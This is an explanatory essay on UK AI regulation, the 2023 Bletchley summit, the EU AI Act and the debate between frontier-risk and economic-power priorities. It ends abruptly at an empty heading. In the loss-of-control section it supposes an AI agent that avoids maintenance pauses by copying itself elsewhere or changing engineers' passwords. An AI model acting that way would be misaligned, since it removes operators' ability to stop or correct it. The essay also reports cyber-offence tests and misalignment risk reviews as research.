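# Will Hutton on UK AI regulation and the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

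## Will Hutton's published views on AI

Will Hutton, born in 1950, is a British political economist and journalist who became widely known for *The State We're In*, a 1995 bestseller on why Britain was in crisis and how it could recover. He worked as an equity broker before becoming economics editor of the BBC's *Newsnight* and then of the *Guardian*, as Eagleton recounts in *Stakeholder Capitalism Again*. He later edited the *Observer*, a Sunday newspaper, and was principal of Hertford College, Oxford, from 2011 to 2020. In 2021 he began a six-year term as president of Britain's Academy of Social Sciences, according to Social Science Space's *Will Hutton on the State of Social Science* (2022). In his books, he has long argued for reforming British capitalism through more investment, a fairer spread of ownership and a more active state.

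During his presidency, Rishi Sunak's government hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The governments there agreed a statement on AI risk, the Bletchley Declaration.

Three terms recur in arguments about that period. "Frontier AI" was the British government's 2023 name for the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can handle many kinds of task. "Loss of control" means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. "Light-touch regulation" means leaving AI to existing regulators and to voluntary commitments by companies, without a new AI law. The European Union, by contrast, was preparing a binding law.

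Despite Hutton's prominence, his views on the summit and UK AI regulation are hard to establish. No column of his devoted to the summit has come to light, so no verdict on it should be attributed to him. This account does not draw on his *Observer* column of 26 January 2025 about AI and Britain, his other newspaper columns about AI, or any passages about AI in his 2024 book, *This Time No Mistakes*. It relies instead on his general economic argument, which he has made at length but which has no stated application to AI, and on the podcast he hosts for the Academy, which has covered AI several times since 2023 but offers questions about it without his answers.

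### The economic argument

Hutton is associated with "stakeholder capitalism", which usually refers to companies that answer to their workers, customers and suppliers as well as their shareholders. Times Higher Education's review of *Them and Us*, his book on fairness in Britain, credits him with pioneering the concept and explains it primarily in terms of ownership. According to the review, the political left should try to equalise the ownership of capital as well as incomes, or at least make the distribution of capital less unfair. The reviewer describes a country in which the poorest quarter of people owned less than 1 per cent of the nation's assets, while the richest 3 per cent owned a sixth.

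The argument depends largely on the distinction between capital and income. People earn wages by working, but capital (shares, property, land) pays its owners whether they work or not, and they can use the proceeds to buy more of it. If a government narrows the gap in wages but leaves ownership alone, some of the inequality will therefore return. Spreading ownership changes what produces the inequality, while taxing and redistributing income each year only reduces it after it arises.

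*This Time No Mistakes* blames Britain's condition on a failure to invest. According to a summary by LSE (2024), which hosted a launch event for the book, the grievous errors of the previous 45 years were all part of an attempt to build a utopia of free markets and a minimal state. That period began in 1979, when Margaret Thatcher became prime minister. Hutton wants a different economic and political philosophy, partly to hold off what the summary calls a nihilist populism. Stephens (2024), in a review of the book, describes that philosophy as a combination of social democracy and progressive liberalism.

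Hutton put the same combination more briefly in an interview published by Social Science Space on 1 November 2022, when he said the most important task was "combining 'the we and the I'". Asked which fundamental problem social scientists should tackle first, he named four areas: economics, governance, changing behaviour to protect the planet, and building institutions that serve both individuals and communities. He did not list technology separately, but the interview appeared about four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people outside the field would have put AI on such a list.

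Reviewers of the 2024 book disagreed about how much of the programme could work. Cairncross, in *Things Can Only Get Better, the Remix*, found it readable and hugely ambitious, but thought some of its assertions about Britain's plight and the cost of leaving the EU did not stand up. She also expected many of its financial, corporate and social reforms never to reach the statute book or the boardroom. Stephens thought the vision compelling but some of the arguments underdeveloped. Eagleton, writing in the *New Left Review*, was the least friendly of the three and described Hutton as a grandee of consultancies and think tanks whose intellectual home is still the right of the Labour Party. On that reading, Hutton writes for people who expect to govern, and hopes a new Labour administration will redeem the mistakes of the last one. He has had such hopes disappointed before, when he believed he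 had converted Tony Blair to stakeholder capitalism but Blair chose a different course.

On AI, someone who accepts this argument would probably ask first who owns the models, the data and the computers that run them, and who collects the returns if machines take over work that people now do for wages. They would also have grounds to distrust light-touch regulation, since the book treats the minimal state as the source of the trouble. Both are inferences from Hutton's economics, and he may not draw either. The argument also has no obvious bearing on loss of control, because a country could spread the ownership of AI companies very widely and still nobody might know how to stop one of their systems.

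A critic of free markets need not be a critic of new technology. Hutton directs a space technology firm, by Eagleton's account, and complains that Britain invests too little. Both suggest that he wants more innovation and wants to change who benefits from it.

### The questions he has put on the air

*The We Society* is an interview series in which Hutton talks to social scientists and public figures. The Academy of Social Sciences makes it in association with two research funders, the Nuffield Foundation and the Leverhulme Trust. The Academy's full episode list, *The We Society Podcast*, has some 90 entries across twelve seasons, including a trailer and a few recaps. Five of them have artificial intelligence in the title. The Academy publishes short publicity notes for each episode, presumably written by its producers. The notes show what Hutton and his guests set out to discuss but not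 what he concluded, and the guests' opinions are their own.

Hutton first took up AI on the programme as a matter of economic history. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Artificial Intelligence and the next Industrial Revolution with Professor Nicholas Crafts*, released on 11 May 2023, covered the long-term merits of Britain's Industrial Revolution and the chance that AI would bring about another. Crafts, an economic historian at the University of Sussex, argued that industrialising first may have hindered Britain in the long run, and he drew lessons from this for handling AI. His argument is awkward for any government that hopes to get rich by moving early. The topic is also close to Hutton's own complaint about national decline, which may be why he wanted to hear about it.

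The Academy then released *Will Artificial Intelligence see us lose our jobs?* (2023) on 11 October, three weeks before the Bletchley summit. The guest was Daniel Susskind, an economist at King's College London who had studied automation for years before ChatGPT. He and Hutton discussed how people's livelihoods would change over the following decade and what governments should do to prepare.

The evidence does not support reading the episode as a reply to Sunak, although Hutton was asking about work while ministers prepared to talk about frontier AI. The Academy of Social Sciences does not mention the summit in its notes, and a social science series would have had good reason to invite an economist of work in any month of 2023. Later episodes of the season covered other subjects, including climate change, the debts of the Global South, food and regional inequality.

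The notes for *Anxiety, Artificial Intelligence and work with Anthony Elliott*, an episode from January 2025, emphasise power. Elliott is a sociologist at the University of South Australia who had just published a book on fear in the digital age. The notes start with warehouses that use AI to fulfil orders, then turn to Silicon Valley and the big technology companies, which they describe as holding the power while governments and the public are "on the side-lines". This is the closest the series' published material on AI comes to a thesis about economic power. But the notes are unsigned and were written to attract listeners, so quoting them as Hutton's opinion would be a mistake.

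Three further conversations followed in April 2026. *AI and the Future of Public Services with Imogen Parker* was about the state's use of AI, including whether the public sector was keeping up with private companies, which had embraced AI, and how public institutions could build and keep people's trust. Parker is an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body within the Nuffield Foundation that studies how data and AI affect society. She had earlier led research at Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people with problems such as debt and benefits, and knew what happens when public services fail to respond to need. The worry about public services differs from the one about Silicon Valley because a public body can misuse AI, or lose the public's confidence by using it badly, even if no company has gained any power over it.

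Two weeks later Hutton spoke to the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz in the Academy of Social Sciences' episode *Whoever holds our data holds the power with Carissa Véliz* (2026). In *Privacy is Power* (2020) she had argued that people need to protect their data to stay free. In *Prophecy*, her latest book when the episode appeared, she turned to the predictions that companies and governments make with such data. She argues that human choices, assumptions and incentives shape these predictions, although people treat them as objective, and she regards them as a form of power over others. For example, a bank might refuse someone a loan because it predicts that they will default. The prediction changes the applicant's life, and nobody will find out whether it was right because the bank never made the loan.

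Véliz's concern with data had already come up on the programme in a first-season episode with Sir Ian Diamond, titled "Every Citizen In The Country Should Have A Voice In Our Data". So Hutton was discussing who should have a say over data before the government made frontier AI the focus of an international meeting.

The season ended with *Harnessing Creative Destruction with Philippe Aghion*. Aghion, a Nobel laureate in economics, studies what Joseph Schumpeter named creative destruction, the process by which innovation makes economies grow while making older methods, industries and jobs obsolete. Aghion believes a thriving economy needs this process, and he and Hutton discussed countries such as Finland where the government supports it. The published description does not mention AI, so the episode is evidence only of how Hutton approaches technological change in general. It does suggest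 the series was not simply a platform for alarm about lost jobs, because Aghion sees some job losses as part of how a country becomes richer and thinks policy should allow them without ruining the people affected.

Later in 2026, Gina Neff appeared in an episode called "Understanding the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society". The title is too broad to show which effects she and Hutton discussed.

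No title in the list refers to the Bletchley summit, AI safety or loss of control. The Academy of Social Sciences also offers a playlist of episodes on AI and data, which it describes in terms of public services, healthcare, work, privacy and democracy. The choice of subjects is consistent and fits Hutton's books, which are about ownership and the role of the state, but it is weaker evidence of what he thinks matters most. The published description of his 32-minute interview with Véliz takes about one minute to read, so he could have raised catastrophic risk with her, or with any of the other guests, without it appearing in the notes.

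Factors other than Hutton's priorities also help explain the guest list. Parker works for an institute inside one of the podcast's two backers. Véliz holds a research fellowship from the other and is a fellow of Hertford College, which Hutton used to run. She and Susskind have both held posts at the same Oxford institute for ethics in AI. None of these connections is improper, but an interviewer who draws on British social science and its funders will meet many people who study work, welfare and data, and few who study whether an advanced AI system could escape human control.

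## What Britain agreed at Bletchley and how its rules differ from the EU's

### The 2023 white paper

The British government set out its approach to AI regulation in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on 29 March 2023, seven months before the Bletchley summit. Existing regulators would deal with AI in their own fields, and there would be no new regulator for AI. The Information Commissioner, for instance, would handle the misuse of personal data, and the medicines regulator would handle AI in healthcare.

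Ministers gave the regulators five principles to apply: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right. The principles had no legal force because the government feared that new statutory requirements would hold back innovation and be slow to change as the technology moved. It expected to give regulators a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles later, when Parliament had time, but would drop the idea if the principles worked well enough without one. Under that duty, a regulator would have had to consider the principles but could still have decided that something else mattered more. The duty would not have applied to AI companies.

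The plan was to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Ministers said a chatbot poses very different risks when it summarises a long article than when it gives medical advice. This division is sensible when each use falls to one regulator. It works less well for a frontier model with many uses, because no regulator is responsible for the model before someone uses it for a particular purpose. Businesses had also told the government that the lack of cross-sector rules was causing uncertainty. The government responded by proposing a central team to monitor risks and look for gaps, and said in its 2024 response to the white paper consultation that it had set one up.

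### Sunak's reasons for waiting

Rishi Sunak defended this policy at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, a week before the summit. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and could help criminals commit fraud and cyber-attacks. He added that humanity could lose control of AI completely in the most unlikely but extreme cases. He thought people did not need to worry about that yet, but that leaders had to take it seriously because so many AI developers were warning about it.

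Even so, Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Sunak said this was partly a matter of principle, because his government would always presume in favour of innovation. He also asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The presumption could justify waiting indefinitely, but a lack of understanding is a reason to wait only until more is known.

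Sunak's remedy for the ignorance was a new AI Safety Institute, which would test models on the government's behalf. He said companies should not be "marking their own homework", because they were competing to build the best models quickly and only governments could properly assess threats to national security. The institute's tests would add to the companies' own, but it would have no power to enforce its findings. The Institute for Government, a think tank, described the domestic side of this policy as light touch.

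### Who went to Bletchley and what they signed

The summit was kept small because the organisers wanted a tightly focused meeting and Bletchley Park had little room, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the confirmed guests as 27 foreign governments, seven international bodies, 46 academic and civil society organisations and 40 industry organisations. Half of the industry group had headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The civil society guests included the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, and the Centre for AI Safety, which is concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. The government's list includes no trade unions.

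On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined a year later. The signatories recognised that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm if people misuse it or fail to control it, and they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to identify shared risks and improve the scientific evidence about them, while each developed its own policies on those risks. They also agreed to support an international research network and meet again in 2024.

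The Declaration is much softer on companies. It says developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and the governments "encourage" them to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. It sets no deadline or penalty. Each country may classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. The signatories also agreed to consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, which is close to the language of Britain's white paper. Sunak's government and the EU could therefore both sign without changing their approaches to regulation.

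Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped to organise the summit as the prime minister's representative, appeared before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November. At the hearing, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), he told MPs that the Declaration was not a treaty and created no formal obligations beyond being a public statement. He thought it was valuable because countries had agreed for the first time on what frontier AI was and what its risks were, and because China had taken part.

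In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) listed three other results: a scientific report on AI risk, further summits in South Korea and France, and an agreement on testing. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would chair the report, which was to summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations.

### Testing before release

The testing agreement came out of a smaller session on the second day. The G7 countries, the EU, Australia, South Korea and Singapore attended, along with leading AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China was in a parallel session for ministers. Clifford denied that there had been any quarrel. He told MPs that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad, that Western ones did not serve customers in China, and that the testing would be too intrusive to arrange between countries that did not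 cooperate on security.

Clifford described the result as a landmark agreement under which the companies would work with governments to test their next models for the most extreme risks before releasing them. The published text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is more cautious. The participants recognised the importance of working together on tests, which should take place before and after release. Governments "plan" to invest in testing and to share what they learn. No company promises to hand over a particular model or to delay a release until the results are in. Clifford acknowledged that the agreement was not a law and that, in theory, a company could withdraw from it the next day.

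The new institute could not hold companies to it either. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), it would test advanced models, carry out research and share information voluntarily. It would look for capabilities that could help attackers, harms to society such as biased advice, weak safeguards, and abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving the people in charge. But it was "not a regulator", and it would neither certify systems as safe nor be responsible for release decisions. A government press release presented the testing agreement more grandly, as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for determining whether their models were safe. That is fair if it means that somebody else would also check the models, but the companies would still make the final decision.

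Emran Mian, the senior official responsible for digital technology, told MPs that the institute had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and that funding would continue at the same level until the end of the decade. Three leading AI companies had agreed during the summer to let the government test their models, but lawyers were still working out the terms. The institute had not asked for the model weights, the numbers that make up the model, because it wanted to test each model in the form the public would get. Clifford said that for a model anyone could download and alter, this would mean testing the full model.

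### The argument with MPs

The hearing took place the day after the King's Speech, in which the government sets out its planned laws. The committee had recommended a narrow AI bill, but the speech did not include one. Mian said ministers had seen no evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed. The Information Commissioner was already enforcing data protection law against AI companies. Parliament had just given Ofcom, the communications regulator, new powers over online safety, and a bill on competition in digital markets was on its way.

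Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, tested this by asking which regulator would stop deepfakes, realistic but false images or recordings, from disrupting an election. Mian named the Electoral Commission but, when Clark asked, did not know whether it had the powers to do so. The government was still considering the question as part of its response to the white paper consultation.

Clark then pointed out that Ofcom and the competition authority had both needed new powers, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if no other regulator did. Mian replied that Parliament was updating the law all the time and that the decision about a further bill was finely balanced. Clark's argument was stronger, because the department had not finished looking for evidence that other regulators needed new powers, so the lack of it counted for little. He had also already warned that the next chance to legislate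 might not come until 2025.

Clifford offered a stronger defence, arguing that outside general-purpose AI, the technology mostly increases the scale of familiar problems. A medicine has to be safe and effective whether a person or a machine designed it, so the medicines regulator needs skilled staff more than it needs new powers. This is persuasive for medicines, but Clifford made an exception for general-purpose AI. He accepted that existing regulators were not enough there and relied on the institute, a testing body with no power to compel anyone.

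### From Sunak to Burnham

Labour won the July 2024 general election after promising binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the new government agreed that Britain needed an AI-specific law and said it would soon consult on one. It also planned to give the institute a legal basis, although the aim was to strengthen its voluntary work with developers.

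The consultation slipped, and on 29 October 2025 the MPs and peers of the Joint Committee on Human Rights heard that it was rumoured to be delayed until the new year. The evidence from that hearing, published by UK Parliament as *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), included a complaint that the bill would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's" and would do little about systems such as ChatGPT. Ministers had already renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said that it would not focus on bias, which had been among its testing priorities in 2023.

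A year later the white paper's arrangement was still in place. At least 13 regulators had some responsibility for AI but none was dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). Regulators told the human rights committee that they needed more money and closer cooperation, and that legal powers alone would not be enough.

In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), published on 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights also concluded that a new law was needed and called for protections covering everyone from the developer of a system to the organisation using it. Its chair, Alex Sobel, wanted a single AI regulator with the power to enforce them. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 20 recommendations, including a ban on software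 that infers people's emotions and a duty on developers to check for harm.

The government replied on 20 November, stressing the role of existing specialist regulators. Ten days later Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, told a committee of senior MPs that common international principles should come before further national legislation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that there was no timetable for an AI bill.

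Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) proposes that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check their work, and AI should serve good purposes and be kept from bad actors. The published outline contains no penalties. Burnham also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered companies the institute's help with independent testing.

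Burnham is more alarmed than Sunak was. He believes that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and calls this a dangerous tipping point. Yet he has put off legislation for a reason that depends on other governments. According to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, he asked for a single set of global principles at the United Nations in September, hours after President Trump had promised to resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". If American agreement has to come first, a British bill could be a long way off. Burnham has at least accepted that governments may need to introduce some safeguards before the G20 summit in November 2027.

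### The EU AI Act

The EU chose a binding law. Its negotiators were still arguing over the AI Act during the Bletchley summit, and Clifford told MPs that they had not settled how, or whether, to regulate the most powerful general-purpose models. They reached a deal that December, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. For most systems, the duties depend on what people use the AI for:

| Risk tier | Example | What the Act requires | Highest fine for companies |
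|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment | Nobody may sell or use it | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| High | Software that ranks job applicants | Risk checks, good data, records and human oversight | €15 million or 3% |
| Limited | Chatbots and deepfakes | People must know that they are dealing with AI | €15 million or 3% |
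| Minimal | Spam filters | Almost nothing new | None specific to this tier |

In each case the limit is the higher of the two figures, except for small companies, which face the lower one.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers must document how their models work, give information to businesses that build on them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must then also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

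The Act has taken effect in stages. The bans began in February 2025 and the duties for new general-purpose models that August. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate the models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and policing. The current text of the Act is the best source for the date that applies to a particular system.

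Clifford argued against this kind of law to MPs, saying that it tries to anticipate everything that could go wrong, right down to the two-person company. He thought the few large companies that could afford to build frontier models should be responsible for safety checks, so that small businesses could use the models with confidence. His criticism is partly fair for a tiny firm selling recruitment software, which would have a lot of paperwork, but much less so for one selling a spam filter. The EU largely agrees with Clifford on frontier models, since it also puts the heaviest duties on the companies that build them, but it makes those duties compulsory.

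### Two systems under both sets of rules

Suppose a police force buys software that predicts whether an arrested person will offend again, and a custody officer looks at the score before deciding what to do with them.

In Britain most of the responsibility falls on the police. Data protection law requires the force to assess the risks to people's rights before it uses the software, and equality law requires it to consider whether the software might discriminate. The company that made the software is bound mainly by its contract with the force, a gap that the human rights committee's proposed duty on developers would fill. The Information Commissioner can order the force to stop using the data, and a court can rule the practice unlawful. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over facial recognition, partly because the force had not done enough to find out whether its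 software was biased. Someone had to know about the cameras to bring that case, but a person in custody may never learn that a score existed. In 2023 the government's standard for publishing details of such algorithms was voluntary for public bodies, and Clark told Mian that it had produced only six reports in more than a year.

In the EU, the rules depend on how the software makes its prediction. If it relies solely on profiling people or on their personality traits, the Act bans it. If it supports an assessment that an officer has based on verifiable facts connected with a crime, the Act treats it as high-risk. Once the high-risk duties apply, the developer must, before selling the system, check the data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that a person can overrule it. The police must assign trained staff to oversee it and, before first using it, assess its effect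 on fundamental rights. A national authority can order the system off the market.

Suppose a company has finished training a frontier model that some of its staff think could help people carry out cyber-attacks. In Britain the company may invite the AI Security Institute to test it. If the institute finds a serious danger, it can tell the company and warn ministers, who can ask for a delay, but no AI law lets the institute or ministers require one. Other regulators can act within their own fields, for example if the company has misused personal data.

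In the EU, the company must notify the Commission that the model has passed the threshold, test it and deal with the risks. The Commission can demand documents, examine the model, order changes, restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company. But it does not license models, so a company can release one without approval, and the Commission may have to act after people have started using it. Its orders also apply only in the EU, so if the Commission withdrew the model from the European market, the company could still sell it in Britain.

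## Whether frontier risk or economic power should come first

Police software and frontier models need different laws, and a government with little parliamentary time has to choose which to write first. Some people would start with the companies and public bodies that already use AI to increase their power over others, while others would start with the risk that a very capable model will help someone cause a catastrophe or that nobody will be able to control it.

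### The case for starting with power

In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Exploitation*, published in the *Observer* three weeks after the summit, Kenan Malik (2023) made the case for putting power first. OpenAI's board had just sacked its chief executive, Sam Altman, and taken him back. Malik argued that a few people already exercise power at the expense of the majority, and that technology helps them consolidate it. He thought these people have an interest in presenting problems as technological rather than social, and as lying in the future. He was also suspicious of "alignment", the effort to make AI follow human values and intentions, because people disagree about values. He pointed out that software for recruitment and criminal justice discriminates because it learns from a human world full of discrimination.

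A company may benefit from talk of extinction even if the danger is real, so its motive proves little about the danger. Malik's own example also weakens his argument. He thought dread of AI had driven the attempt to remove Altman, and a fear that nearly removed a company's chief executive does not obviously serve that company's interests.

The AI Now Institute, an American research body, published a more detailed argument about Britain in early 2024. The essay starts from Google's purchase of DeepMind, a London company, ten years earlier. Britain had 7.2 per cent of the citations in the top 100 recent AI papers, but only 1.9 per cent without DeepMind. It had 1.4 per cent of the world's computing capacity, and DeepMind had said that one reason it sold was to get access to computing power. The essay concludes that ministers measured success by start-ups and private investment, and rarely said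 what the economy needed an AI industry for. They could have blocked takeovers, bought stakes in important companies or used access to health service data to influence what companies built, but they made little attempt to. The figures are now old, but they support the claim that Britain is dependent better than Malik's evidence supports his claim about motives.

Hutton's complaints about low investment and the minimal state put him nearer to this camp than the other. He could make them without sharing Malik's judgement about technology, that fears of extinction are fantasy. The essay also warns against "declinism", a deep insecurity about Britain's place in the world, and that warning could apply to some of Hutton's own work.

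### The case for starting with frontier risk

James Phillips, a former science and technology adviser to the prime minister, made the opposite case in *Mind games* (2023), published in the *Spectator* a few days before the summit. AI researchers had told his team that they were much closer to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, than anyone was saying in public. Some were frightened because their systems did things they could neither understand nor predict. Phillips wrote that the companies knew the risks, but each feared becoming irrelevant if it slowed down.

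He wanted an independent body to appraise the risks and a proper audit before companies released the next generation of models. He also suggested a cap on the computing power used for training, "kill switches" for dangerous models, and an international laboratory so that no single company would be in charge. He was close to Malik on the question of power, since he thought it was in nobody's interest for a few private companies to control both superintelligence and its oversight.

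After the summit, Calum Chace, who writes about the future of AI, went further and called finding a safe path to superintelligence the most important challenge humanity faces this century, and perhaps ever.

Much of the disagreement is about how to weigh irreversible harms. A court can overturn an unfair decision and a regulator can break up a monopoly, usually late, but nobody could correct a mistake that killed most people. Someone can therefore put frontier risk first while thinking it unlikely. A critic can fairly reply that concentrated power may also become permanent, especially if its holders own technology that everybody else depends on, but this makes control of frontier models more urgent for both camps.

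### The summit's critics and defenders

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day at Bletchley and defended the meeting in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He calls himself a "securo-pragmatist", someone who sees AI as a set of useful technologies that bring separate and manageable problems, from biased public services to easier access to biological weapons. He does not put extinction first among them.

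Critics complained that great powers and very rich companies dominated the guest list. Martin granted that the discussion needed far more than a hundred or so people, and that countries such as Nigeria, Brazil and India would want a greater say. But he thought the only alternative was no summit, and that global rules would be worth little without China. This is a good reason for holding the meeting, but it does not explain why companies got so many of the seats and trade unions got none.

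The complaint about focusing on distant risks predated the summit. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. Chace agreed that privacy, bias and disinformation were important, but thought it absurd to treat the safety of a future superintelligence as worthless. He scorned the idea that technology executives talk about extinction to hide the harm they are doing now.

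Martin was closer to the critics on this point. He recalled that governments had prepared for a "Cyber 9/11", a threat that turned out to be almost non-existent, while paying less attention to the flaws in ordinary software that let criminals steal data every day. He feared that hype about extinction would divert effort in the same way.

Sunak's closeness to the companies embarrassed even people who thought the summit had gone well. He interviewed Elon Musk on stage afterwards, and Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, found the conversation "oddly deferential". Musk predicted that work would become optional, and Sunak did not challenge him.

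The larger worry was regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. Martin answered that governments could not make progress without the firms that were investing billions in the technology. Chace accepted that capture was a danger but said it was no excuse for leaving the industry unregulated. Before the summit, Phillips had warned that relying on companies' goodwill would invite capture. The testing agreement at Bletchley did rely on their goodwill, and neither Martin nor Chace really answers the warning.

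The testing agreement was still the most promising result. The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* dismissed the Declaration as a jumble of platitudes that added nothing to a 2021 UNESCO text, but said the testing agreement could have more substance if the companies genuinely cooperated.

### Whether a machine needs feelings to take control

People sometimes dismiss the risk of losing control of AI, arguing that machines have no feelings or values and so cannot want to dominate anyone. Malik made a related argument in 2023, saying that ChatGPT was superb at predicting the next word but could not grasp what words meant, and that alarm about AI came from overestimating its abilities.

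Loss of control does not require a computer to become ambitious or resentful, so the point about feelings is a good answer only to stories in which one does. Developers train a system by rewarding results they can measure, and those may differ from the results they want. Suppose a company trains an AI agent to keep a website running and scores it on the hours the site is online. Engineers sometimes pause the agent for repairs, which lowers the score. If the agent is good at planning, it may find that it can avoid the pauses by copying itself to another machine or changing the engineers' passwords. To do this, it needs only to find actions that raise the score and be able to carry them out.

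A lack of values is not much protection either, because a system that didn't care about the engineers would have one less reason to hold back. The system also need not match a person in every respect to be dangerous. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could threaten humanity's existence without reaching human-level intelligence.

Sceptics would do better to ask whether training produces goals that people did not intend, whether a system with such goals would be capable enough to act on them, and whether ordinary precautions would fail. These questions are about behaviour, so researchers can test them without settling whether a machine is conscious.

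Malik's question about whose values AI should follow also remains unanswered even if engineers can stop a system, because they control it for their employer, whose wishes may differ from the public's.

### The evidence from 2026

Later tests count against Malik's low estimate of AI's abilities. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. In April the institute had reported the first model to complete an easier test, against a small and weakly defended network, which it did in only 3 of 10 attempts. The network in the December test had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in.

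Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, while an older OpenAI model failed every time. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. The institute's chief executive said his staff had expected the network to hold for much longer.

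The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore shows what a capable attacker might do with an unprotected model, not that a member of the public could do the same. It is also not evidence of loss of control, because people had told the models to attack. But the result makes it much harder to argue that AI systems are too limited to be dangerous.

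METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has looked more directly at misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on safeguards and training, so their reassurance will weaken as models improve. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

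In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar judgement about the use of AI to speed up AI research. METR judged the risk of catastrophe from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Neither review supports the view that disaster is imminent or Malik's word "fantasy".

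The evidence on jobs also shows modest effects so far, with larger ones forecast. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies have blamed on AI, and compared them with 319,000 new construction jobs in building data centres. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, the layoff count starts in May 2023 and rose by about 1,200 in October 2026, well below its average of roughly 5,000 a month. Marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology have been hit hardest.

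The count depends on what employers choose to say. A company can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and the total leaves out people companies never hired. Wilkins notes that evidence of productivity gains at work is still scarce, which is a reason to doubt that machines have taken over all of those jobs. The construction jobs do not make up for the losses, because few redundant graphic designers can move into building data centres.

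Low layoff numbers in a good year may also mislead. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, and that the bank estimates AI could displace one in 11 workers. Cameron (2026), in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, reports that the bank expects a larger effect only after 2027. People who put economic harm first therefore rely on forecasts for their most serious claims about jobs, though they often call frontier risk speculative.

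Layoff figures are also a poor measure of economic power. A country could lose few jobs and still depend on a handful of foreign companies for its most important technology. The AI Now Institute's essay argues that Britain is dependent in this way. Measuring those companies' power requires figures on ownership, profits, prices and access to computing power.

### Whether one fear crowds out the other

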